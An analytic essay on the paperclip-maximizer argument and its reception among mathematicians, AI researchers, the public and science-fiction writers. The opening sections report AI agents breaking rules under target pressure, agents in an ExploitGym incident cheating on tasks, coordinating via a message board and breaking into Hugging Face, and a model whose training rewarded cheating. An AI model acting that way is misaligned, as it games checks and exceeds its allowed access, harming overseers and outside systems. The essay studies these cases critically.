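### Pressure to hit a target

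Few people use AI to win hacking contests, so it matters whether agents also break rules in office work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which 12 leading models of the time attempted multi-step tasks. In each task, the model's success depended on a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules.

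Each scenario had a *mandated* version, in which the instructions directly required the result, and an *incentivized* version, in which the model was only under pressure to perform well. One objection to such experiments is that a model ordered to get a result by any means may simply be obeying. The incentivized version addresses this objection because any decision to break a rule is more clearly the model's own.

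The share of cases in which a model broke the rules ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and for most models it was at least a quarter. Many models that had broken a rule later judged their own conduct unethical when the researchers asked about it. So, like Opus 4.7, they could recognize what people would object to and do it anyway. The 0.0% score shows that a capable model can work under the same pressure without breaking the rules, at least in these scenarios.

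Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories and essays about dangerous AI, and they may produce what such a text would contain. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which presents a method for tracing a model's answers to its training texts, includes an example. The researchers asked a model for a plan to produce a large number of paperclips and invited it to think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. It proposed to acquire resources and build a massive automated factory. Because the prompt strongly suggested that answer, it is not evidence that the model had its own goal of acquiring resources.

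Role-play probably had some part in the 2026 incidents too, since one of Anthropic's tests cast Claude as an employee attacking his own company. That is a good reason not to infer hidden desires from a model's behaviour, but a model playing a part can still do real damage if it has real tools. Mythos 5 treated the computers downloading its package as scripted actors in the exercise, but 15 real systems ran the code.

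### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A system that fails at random is a different kind of danger from one that steadily pursues the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models become more capable. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

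error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its average squared error is 9. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias, but its variance is 9, so its average squared error is the same. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A paperclip maximizer would resemble the first model, because it would miss what people want in the same way every time.

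The researchers tested three leading models of 2025 and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The pattern also appeared when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain it.

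Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

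Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. This is evidence against expecting every capable system to behave like a maximizer. They acknowledge an important limit, which is that the training objective and the intended goal were practically the same in their tasks. They expect that if developers train a system on a flawed objective, the bias from that flaw will dominate as the system becomes more capable, because the other sources of error shrink.

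OpenAI's internal model fits that warning, since its training had rewarded cheating. Hundreds of its agents worked towards the same wrong goal, even though they got in each other's way, disagreed about what was acceptable and spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist.

Communication between agents may be part of the reason. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers over many attempts reduces variance, because random errors cancel out. Averaging 32 attempts cuts the variance to about a thirty-second. A message board instead lets every agent use a way in that one of them has found, so a group of erratic agents can be more dangerous than its typical member. The paper's experiments don't cover this, because each attempt ran separately.

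### The Riemann hypothesis without the takeover

Minsky imagined a program that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, AI helped prove it, and no such takeover occurred. This is a counterexample to the idea that any sufficiently capable system will seize whatever resources it can when people give it a very hard problem.

It is weaker evidence about Minsky's program, which was supposed to have no goal except the proof. An AI that works on a theorem because someone asked it to may also have learned to respect limits, as GPT-4o's answers to Thorstad about curing cancer suggested. Even an AI without such limits would have little reason to seize more computers if the ones it had were enough. People supplied the resources and the task ended once the AI had helped to find a proof, so nobody learned what it would have done if it had kept failing.

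The ExploitGym incident comes closer to testing that, because the trouble was concentrated among agents that couldn't complete their tasks honestly and didn't give up. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark.

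Both cases involve finite goals, a proof in one and a flag in the other. OpenAI is now training its models to recognize when a task is broken or impossible and then ask for clarification or stop safely, which would give them an acceptable way to finish without succeeding. A machine that always prefers one more paperclip has no comparable way to finish, and the success with the Riemann hypothesis is very little evidence of how such a machine would behave.

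## How have mathematicians and AI researchers received the argument?

Mathematicians warned about machines with the wrong purpose decades before the paperclip scenario appeared. In July 2026, one of the most honoured mathematicians announced that he was leaving the field to work on AI safety. Few of his colleagues have followed him, and many of their fears about AI concern their jobs. Surveys suggest that many AI researchers share the worry about misaligned AI without knowing the argument for it. The evidence on whether hearing the argument changes people's minds is mixed.

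### Early warnings

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was struck by a program that had learned to beat its author at checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that such machines could find strategies nobody had foreseen and act on them too fast for people to step in. He concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the games score victory wrongly, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

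Wiener's machine has the wrong goal and people can't stop it, much as in the paperclip scenario. But Wiener's machine is hard to stop because it is fast, whereas Bostrom's also resists being stopped.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. In a 1965 paper he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't dwell on that condition, and he thought human survival depended on building the machine soon. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), by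 1998 Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

In the early 2010s, MIRI tried to turn the worry into mathematical problems. If people might not recover from the first serious mistake with a superintelligence, its designers can't rely on trial and error and would want something closer to a proof. MIRI held workshops for mathematicians and looked for parts of the problem they could work on without knowing much about AI.

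One of these pieces concerned a machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will be safe. Suppose the new version will also act on proofs. The machine then has to establish that whatever the new version proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, gets in the way. For any formal system T of the usual kind and any statement S,

if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

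If S is a false statement, such as 0 = 1, and T can prove that it never proves S, then T also proves S. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true, and a machine that requires such a proof can trust only successors that reason with a weaker system than its own. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013.

Any agent, including a paperclip maximizer, would face a similar problem if it wanted to improve itself and be certain of keeping its goal. But a mathematician can enjoy the problem without expecting anyone to build such an agent, so interest in MIRI's problems didn't imply agreement with the larger argument. MIRI later mostly gave up hope of finishing this work in time. In a 2026 online discussion, people who knew the work gave different reasons for its slow progress. One thought many of the problems were either too vague to state as mathematics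 or too hard to solve. Another thought alignment was more of a philosophical problem than a mathematical one.

### Baez and Aaronson

The mathematical physicist John Baez gave the argument a long and friendly hearing in a three-part interview with Yudkowsky on his blog in 2011. Baez was then moving from quantum gravity to environmental problems. Yudkowsky argued that one more talented person would make more difference in AI, because a great many people already worked on the environment. Baez discussed this with his readers and decided to keep working on environmental problems.

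Fifteen years later, Baez gave another interview. In Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regrets not having said in it that AI wastes energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that oligarchs are using it to extract money from everyone. Zarin's fear that AI would make a career in mathematics pointless had surprised and distracted him. He doesn't list extinction, but the list covers only what he forgot to mention, not all his views.

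Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, moved some way towards Yudkowsky's position. In 2008 he wrote that superhuman AI was probably a long way off and that other problems were more urgent. In 2022 he took leave to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He said he belonged to a "Reform" school of alignment rather than Yudkowsky's "Orthodox" one. The Reform school studies the failings of systems that researchers can already test.

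Aaronson discussed the paperclip maximizer in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). He observed that, on the orthodox account, the machine would understand moral philosophy better than any human, because that would help it deceive people, yet it would never use this knowledge to question its goal. He accepted that such a machine was possible, but not that it was the obvious thing to expect. He thought that intelligence and decency go together to some extent in people, and gave the example of the German academics who became Nazis, most of whom he considered second-rate.

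German professors are weak evidence about machines, because they had human brains and upbringings. But Aaronson was disputing what is likely, and the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't rebut him.

### Tsimerman's announcement

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. When asked about AI at the winners' press conference, he said he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks he can best work on it inside an AI laboratory.

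The decision surprised people who hadn't been following him. He had written the taxonomy of "omnicidal futures" with Andrew Critch the year before, and had told an interviewer there was "a good chance" of AI leading to human extinction. He said he would support a total pause in AI development but doubted it would happen.

Tsimerman also expects AI to take over mathematical research, which he presents as a separate matter. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports his forecast that AI would do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist. He hopes mathematicians can instead help understand how groups of AI agents behave and prove that they won't act in unintended ways. In September he announced the Mathematical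 AI Safety Institute, where he is co-founder and scientific director (Be Giant, *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*).

His forecast about mathematics has done well so far. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that within weeks, mathematicians used AI models to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize and the first to be solved in 20 years. That is some reason to trust his sense of how capable these systems will become, which bears on the argument's first premise, but much less reason to trust anyone's estimate of what goals they will have. The taxonomy describes how extinction could happen without assigning probabilities, and "a good chance" isn't the result of a calculation that others could check.

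Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, joined the new institute's scientific advisory panel although he didn't share Tsimerman's degree of concern. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Climate change had long been his "anxiety of choice", and he had partly avoided the subject of AI because he was afraid of what he might conclude. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He had never read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, because he had heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

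In January 2025, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He suspects this was because he had little to offer except objections that Yudkowsky had answered many times. His main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us, and it wasn't clear that AI wants anything. The usual answer is that behaviour is what matters. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and we can see that without settling whether they wanted anything.

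Gowers makes a simple case for getting mathematicians involved. If their work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives on average:

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million.

The multiplication is right, but nobody knows how to estimate the 0.1. If supporters could choose that number, they could make almost any project look worthwhile, even one that made matters slightly worse. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would have a far bigger effect than better theory, especially in the short term.

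### Fear for jobs and fear of extinction

Scientific American reports that many mathematicians saw Tsimerman's move to OpenAI as a betrayal. Some thought he was irresponsible to stoke young people's fears about their prospects and naïve to expect to change OpenAI from within. Some even thought he shouldn't have received the medal, which is meant to encourage a lifetime of mathematics. One professor told Coda Story off the record that it was "a dick move". Outside mathematics, a machine-learning professor quoted by BetaKit compared the move to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

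These complaints are not about whether AI might kill everyone, a question Tsimerman's critics mostly don't discuss. If he is right that it might, discouraging a few graduate students is a minor harm by comparison, but if he is wrong, he has frightened them and given up a brilliant career for nothing. Tsimerman told Scientific American that he wanted to break a taboo against saying things that are true but scary.

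Mathematicians can be very hostile to AI for reasons quite different from those that worry Tsimerman, and their wording can make it hard to tell which fear they mean. In an essay quoted by Coda Story, the doctoral student Tasmin Chu calls language models an "existential threat" to the mathematical community. The mathematician Max Weinreich calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics and wants his colleagues to oppose its development. He told Coda Story that he was concerned about the environmental and financial effects of the AI boom.

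Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the same congress. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. Yu Deng, another of the year's Fields medallists, expected people to keep supplying new theories while AI handled the technical details. The pessimists mostly talked about training, funding and what would be left for people to do.

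Either of these fears could come true without the other. AI could put every mathematician out of work and never hurt anyone, or it could become dangerous while people were still better at inventing new theories. The two fears share the assumption that AI will become much more capable than people. Someone who has just watched a machine solve the problem they were working on may find that assumption easier to accept, but it is only one premise of the argument.

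In July 2026, a mathematician wrote on LessWrong that explaining Yudkowsky and Soares's book to colleagues the year before had earned him "incredulous stares". He still got the stares, but now colleagues also asked, "So what should I do now?" He thought their sense of doom was mostly about losing their jobs, so the question may not show that they had accepted anything about extinction. He was alarmed that leading mathematicians were going to work at OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes.

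He also reported that he had helped persuade about 20 people he knew personally that the chance of doom was above 5%, by stating his views when the subject came up and pointing people to the book. He suspected that this worked only because they already trusted him, and he said he sometimes had to be forceful to keep them from drifting to more comfortable topics. The 20 conversions may therefore reflect their trust in him or his persistence rather than the strength of the argument.

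### Does mathematical training help?

Much of the paperclip argument is in a style that mathematicians use every day. It starts from an exact definition of an agent and works out what follows, without first establishing that such an agent exists. It also depends on an extreme case, which mathematicians look for on purpose because a single counterexample refutes a general claim. A coherent description of one brilliant paperclip maximizer would refute the claim that every highly intelligent being would have sensible goals. The mathematician Häggström defends the orthogonality thesis in this spirit. Readers without mathematical training may get stuck on how silly paperclips are, which doesn't affect whether the counterexample works.

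The same training ought to make mathematicians alert to the difference between showing that something exists and showing that it is common. They might be quicker than others to grant that a dangerous AI could exist, but also to point out that this doesn't make one likely.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, thinks a taste for abstract argument is the problem. In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, he called AI risk string theory for computer programmers, because it was fun to think about and impossible to test by experiment. He said people could build palaces of thought from first principles and then pull up the ladder behind them. He distrusted anyone who could follow a long chain of abstract reasoning to a preposterous conclusion and feel confident it was true.

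Cegłowski also recommended looking at the argument from outside, by considering the people who make it. If people in robes and beads, living on a remote compound, presented you with a case you couldn't refute, he argued, you would still be wise to conclude that they were a cult. He saw similar warning signs in a movement whose members believed that a small group of clever people had to save the world. He also had objections to the argument itself. One was that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a real paperclip maximizer might spend its time writing poems about paperclips or quarrelling about them online.

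His point about long chains has some arithmetic behind it. In a proof, every step is certain, so a hundred steps are as safe as one. The case for AI risk isn't like that. Suppose each of its five premises has a 90% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%,

and if each has a 70% chance, it is about 17%. Someone used to proofs may feel that a chain of plausible steps is much stronger than it is. But 17% would still be a terrible risk. The arithmetic counts against being sure of disaster, and it gives no support to ignoring the possibility.

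Cegłowski's complaint that experiments are impossible is now only partly true. Researchers can watch AI agents cheat, ignore limits and help each other do both, as the ExploitGym agents did, but these experiments can't show what a superintelligence would do. The comparison with a cult is useful for deciding which arguments to spend time on, but an argument isn't false because odd people believe it. Dismissing the whole subject this way is also harder than it was in 2016, because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, now say that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

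Individual cases can't show whether mathematical training makes people more receptive to the argument. Wiener, Good and Tsimerman chose to write or speak about the danger, while mathematicians who never considered it left no record of that. The LessWrong mathematician picked the people he talked to, and nobody knows how many people in other professions he would have convinced with the same effort. To find out, someone would have to present the same argument to mathematicians and to similar people without the training, and compare the results.

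### What AI researchers know about the argument

AI researchers disagree sharply about the danger. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, with Yann LeCun, a founder of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. In a large survey of conference authors cited by Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

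To find out what explains such differences, Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. About one in ten of those invited by email took part, and 87 respondents reached the last third of the questionnaire. The table covers some of the statements, giving the share who agreed and each group's average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

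| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
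| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, just as an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it. The 77% figure, which Field's summary gives as 78%, therefore doesn't necessarily show broad agreement with people such as Yudkowsky.

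Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field's summary says that only 21% "had heard of" the idea, which makes the gap look larger than it was. Yet 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, so many respondents must have reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term.

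Respondents who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of the correlation). For the statement about turning AIs off, the correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for 9% of the variation. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

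The figures don't establish this, because worry may lead people to read about AI safety rather than the reverse. A small group of specialists can also produce the whole pattern. Suppose a survey covers 100 people, 10 of them safety researchers who all know the term and are all worried. Of the other 90, 18 know the term and 72 don't, and half of each group is worried. In total, 19 of the 28 people who know the term are worried (68%), compared with 36 of the 72 who don't (50%). Knowing the term seems to make people worry, but it makes no difference among the other 90, and the safety researchers may have learned it after they became worried. Most of Field's safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in AI safety, so they were probably both informed and concerned.

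In a more direct test, Field's survey had respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. With roughly 22 people for each passage, the test could have detected only a large effect, so it neither supports nor refutes the idea that learning the argument persuades people.

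### Ninety-seven conversations

Longer conversations may have more effect than a short passage. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented the argument through an imaginary AI chief executive. Its owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, but they have trouble turning everything they care about into instructions a machine can follow. The AI then notices that its plans fail when people shut it off. If its owners want a one-page memo before approving a plan, the AI can leave out whatever might make them say no.

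The first part of the argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded to it, 55 called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the second part, about shutdown, 55 did. At least 18 people called the first part both valid and invalid in a single conversation, and at least 15 did the same with the second.

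Their objections were mostly about likelihood. Some thought that developers wouldn't give an AI an objective that led to such behaviour, or that people and other AIs would monitor it. Others expected normal development to solve the problem, or pointed out that humans aren't perfectly aligned either. These researchers could agree that the AI chief executive would be dangerous and still doubt that anyone would build it.

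The interviews are also evidence against the idea that people reject the argument because they are unfamiliar with it. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted its first part had never heard of AI alignment, and people who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept that part. Forty people heard the argument from a patient interviewer and never called it valid.

When Gates's team followed up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but a lasting effect isn't necessarily agreement, and people may overstate the effect of an interview if they liked the interviewer. There was no comparison group. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of that work. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT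 existed, when 22% of the researchers thought humanity would never develop very general AI, most often because they didn't see how the methods of the day could lead to it. Many of them may have changed their minds since.

The interviews allow a rough check on the claim about mathematical training. Among the 16 researchers whose published interests were in mathematics or theory, 56% never accepted the first part of the argument, compared with 42% of all respondents, a difference of about two people in the group. Among those who described their own field as theory, the figure was 44%. In Field's survey, respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced topic in probability, were more inclined to say that AI better than the best scientists is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Both samples are small and include only people who work on AI, but neither gives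 any sign that mathematical people are easier to convince.

### Testing the arguments on the public

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has compared different arguments. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Nathan Young and a co-author describe four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, said how compelling they found it, and gave a new estimate.

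The argument closest to the paperclip argument was called "competent non-aligned agents". AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarizes it as the claim that people will build AIs that pursue goals and won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. According to the argument, the AIs will be competent enough to gain power and will steer the future in ways that are bad for people.

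In the main poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates after reading an argument, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Participants who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often, perhaps because it is hard to set a slider to the same number twice. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

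The pollsters also included a control, an "argument" that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. So when people call an argument for AI risk compelling, they may mean very little by it.

These participants weren't researchers, and a paragraph on a screen is a poor substitute for a book or a conversation. But longer discussion doesn't guarantee agreement either. In a forecasting project, sceptics and worried people discussed their differences at length, in writing and on video calls. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments weren't why they changed their estimates.

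The AI Impacts poll offers a comparison for the LessWrong mathematician's 20 acquaintances. Before reading any arguments, the median participant gave an 11% chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment. That question covers more than extinction and assumes that very advanced AI arrives, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an estimate above 5% would not have been unusual among these Americans. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand moved participants most, ahead of those about dangerous new agents like the paperclip maximizer. The argument that experts are worried moved them least, which suggests that a Fields medallist's alarm may do little to persuade the public.

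## How have science-fiction writers and readers received it?

Science-fiction writers told stories like the paperclip scenario decades before Bostrom's paper. Yet several well-known writers have dismissed the argument or read it as a story about something else, usually capitalism. Readers have argued with them at length online, and some of the anonymous comments are as good as the published replies.

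### Brooms, humanoids and automatic factories

In Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't know the spell that stops it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves fetch water. The Greek writer Lucian told much the same story around AD 150, with a pestle instead of a broom.

The enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" bears the apprentice no malice, and fetching water is a sensible task. The broom does harm because it never treats the task as finished. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, it doesn't plan. A maximizer would have foreseen that the apprentice would attack it with an axe, and hidden the axe. The apprentice is also lucky that his master comes home and breaks the spell.

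Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, comes much closer. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a quiet town with a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over by ordinary commercial means. They offer free trials, deposit a large sum at the local bank, and ask Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, to sign over his property in exchange for their service. When he says he would rather look after himself, a humanoid tells him the Prime Directive makes that impossible. Another, working for the police, says driving is too dangerous for human beings.

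By the end, the humanoids forbid everything risky and make people who resist happy by operating on their brains. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them so that nobody could misuse them, which means he can't correct them either. He tries to destroy the central brain that controls them, but fails.

Like the paperclip maximizer, the humanoids have a fixed goal, great competence and a way of spreading from planet to planet, but their goal is to look after people. Humanity survives in perfect safety but loses its freedom, which the Prime Directive did not mention. That makes the story more like Russell's cancer example than like paperclips. It also avoids the objection that nobody would choose such a goal, because Sledge chose it after his discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet. Williamson wrote the story just after the atomic bombings, when he was worried about inventions made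 with the best intentions. It won a Prometheus Hall of Fame award in 2018. In an appreciation of the story, William H. Stoddard presents it as a comment on earlier fiction about benevolent robots.

Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955) is about automatic factories built to supply people during a world war. The survivors want to run production themselves, but the factories go on delivering goods and using up the planet's resources. When some of the survivors destroy a delivery, the truck unloads an identical replacement. They pretend to be disgusted by the milk, receive a complaints form, and describe the product as "thoroughly pizzled", hoping the nonsense will make the factory send someone they can talk to. It sends a machine that can talk but can't grasp concepts, and they can't persuade it to shut the network down. They then trick neighbouring factories into a war over scarce materials. In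 the ruins of one factory, they find it sending out metal seeds that will grow into miniature factories.

The seeds resemble Bostrom's self-copying space probes, and the factories consume resources much as his AI does. The factories aren't very intelligent, though, and the men outwit them more than once. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things. Omohundro's argument implies that a factory able to plan would try to survive even without such an instinct.

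All three stories fit the instruction reading of the paperclip scenario, in which somebody chooses a purpose and the servant carries it out too well. None fits the training reading, in which the AI develops a goal that nobody chose. Newer fiction may not cover that reading either. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) observes that most AI in use today is some form of machine learning and that science fiction has been "curiously slow, even reluctant" to reflect this. People who know AI mainly from stories may therefore expect harm to come from how an order is worded.

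In 2009 the philosopher Susan Schneider reprinted Bostrom's 2003 paper in her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, next to a chapter on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Her list of related works for that part of the book includes *Terminator*, which is about the kind of hostile machine that the paperclip example was meant to replace. According to Booktopia's list of contents, the second edition replaces the paper with excerpts from *Superintelligence*, and its related works include "Autofac", which matches the paperclip scenario much better than *Terminator* does.

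### What the SF Signal panel said

In 2013, Kristin Centorcelli of the website SF Signal asked eleven science-fiction authors whether AI threatens humanity. An *Aeon* magazine article had prompted the question. In it, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that an AI might tear the Earth apart to make huge solar panels, as a step towards some other goal. The site io9 quoted seven of the writers in *Science fiction authors decide*, published on Gizmodo, and described most of the responses as critical and even a bit dismissive.

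Karl Schroeder engaged most closely with the argument. He thought that people who worry about AI had imagined artificial intelligence but not "Artificial Desire", which he considered the more important invention. If engineers have to add desires separately, he argued, an AI that acts in its own interest is "a completely avoidable design failure". Bostrom's 2003 story also describes a design failure, so the two differ mainly over how easy it is to avoid. Schroeder assumed that somebody would have to choose to add desires. But developers now train systems to complete long tasks, and that training produces some persistence in pursuing goals, whether or not anybody calls it desire.

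Neal Asher asked how a vast intelligence would change the world if it couldn't pick up a screwdriver, and told doubters to "go ask Stephen Hawking about that". Pinker makes the same objection with his brain in a vat. But Hawking is a strange example, because he could hardly move and still had a great deal of influence through people who read his books and acted on what he told them. James Lovegrove, on the same panel, imagined people founding churches to worship an AI too advanced to understand, with a caste of priests who seized power by interpreting it. Such an AI wouldn't need a body, because its worshippers could do physical tasks for it.

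Wesley Chu pointed out that futurists promised flying cars in the 1920s and that there is still no moon base or cure for the common cold. That record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, whether of doom or of safety. Chu's list also includes only things that people expected and didn't get, leaving out developments that took everybody by surprise.

Guy Haley considered unthinking machines the greater danger. He mentioned the sorcerer's brooms, the "gray goo" of tiny self-copying machines in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, and the robots in Stephen Baxter's novel *Evolution*, which people send to make Mars habitable but which take the planet apart instead. Unthinking machines can do damage, but people can usually outwit them, as Dick's survivors do for a while. The paperclip maximizer is frightening because it combines the kind of mindless task that worried Haley with the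 intelligence to carry it out very well.

James K. Decker came closest to agreeing with Bostrom. He expected a conscious AI to be so inhuman that nobody could guess what it would do. Told to maximize human happiness, it might keep every person immobilized, with a feeding tube and a wire to the brain's pleasure centers. Loosemore attacked a very similar scenario the following year. Part of his criticism applies to Decker's version, because Decker's machine acts "without the ability to understand why that would be horrible". In the careful version of the argument, the machine can understand why and still not care.

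### Chiang and Stross on corporations

Ted Chiang, whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*, was more interested in why technologists find the scenario plausible than in whether it could happen. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries improves itself until it decides to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for people to understand. Technologists instead imagine something that grows exponentially, crushes its competitors and gains an absolute monopoly. According to Chiang, this is what every tech startup wishes it could do, and technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

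Chiang writes that the fears about AI are probably genuine and reflect an inability to think of moderation as a virtue. He notes that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg was rather complacent about AI, even though warning loudly about it would have helped distract people from Facebook.

Chiang used to find it odd that the AI in these scenarios could solve problems beyond any human but couldn't consider whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the missing ability "insight", by which he means recognizing patterns in one's own behaviour. Then he realized that such machines already surround us, and "we just call them corporations". In his view, the people who run corporations are capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He finds it ironic that people want to give AI human goals when nobody made sure that Facebook's and Amazon's goals matched the public good.

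The novelist Charles Stross made the same comparison that month in *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argues that they are artificial, are legally persons, and pursue goals using people as replaceable as the cells in a body. He calls Tesla a battery maximizer and says SpaceX maximizes the payload it puts into orbit.

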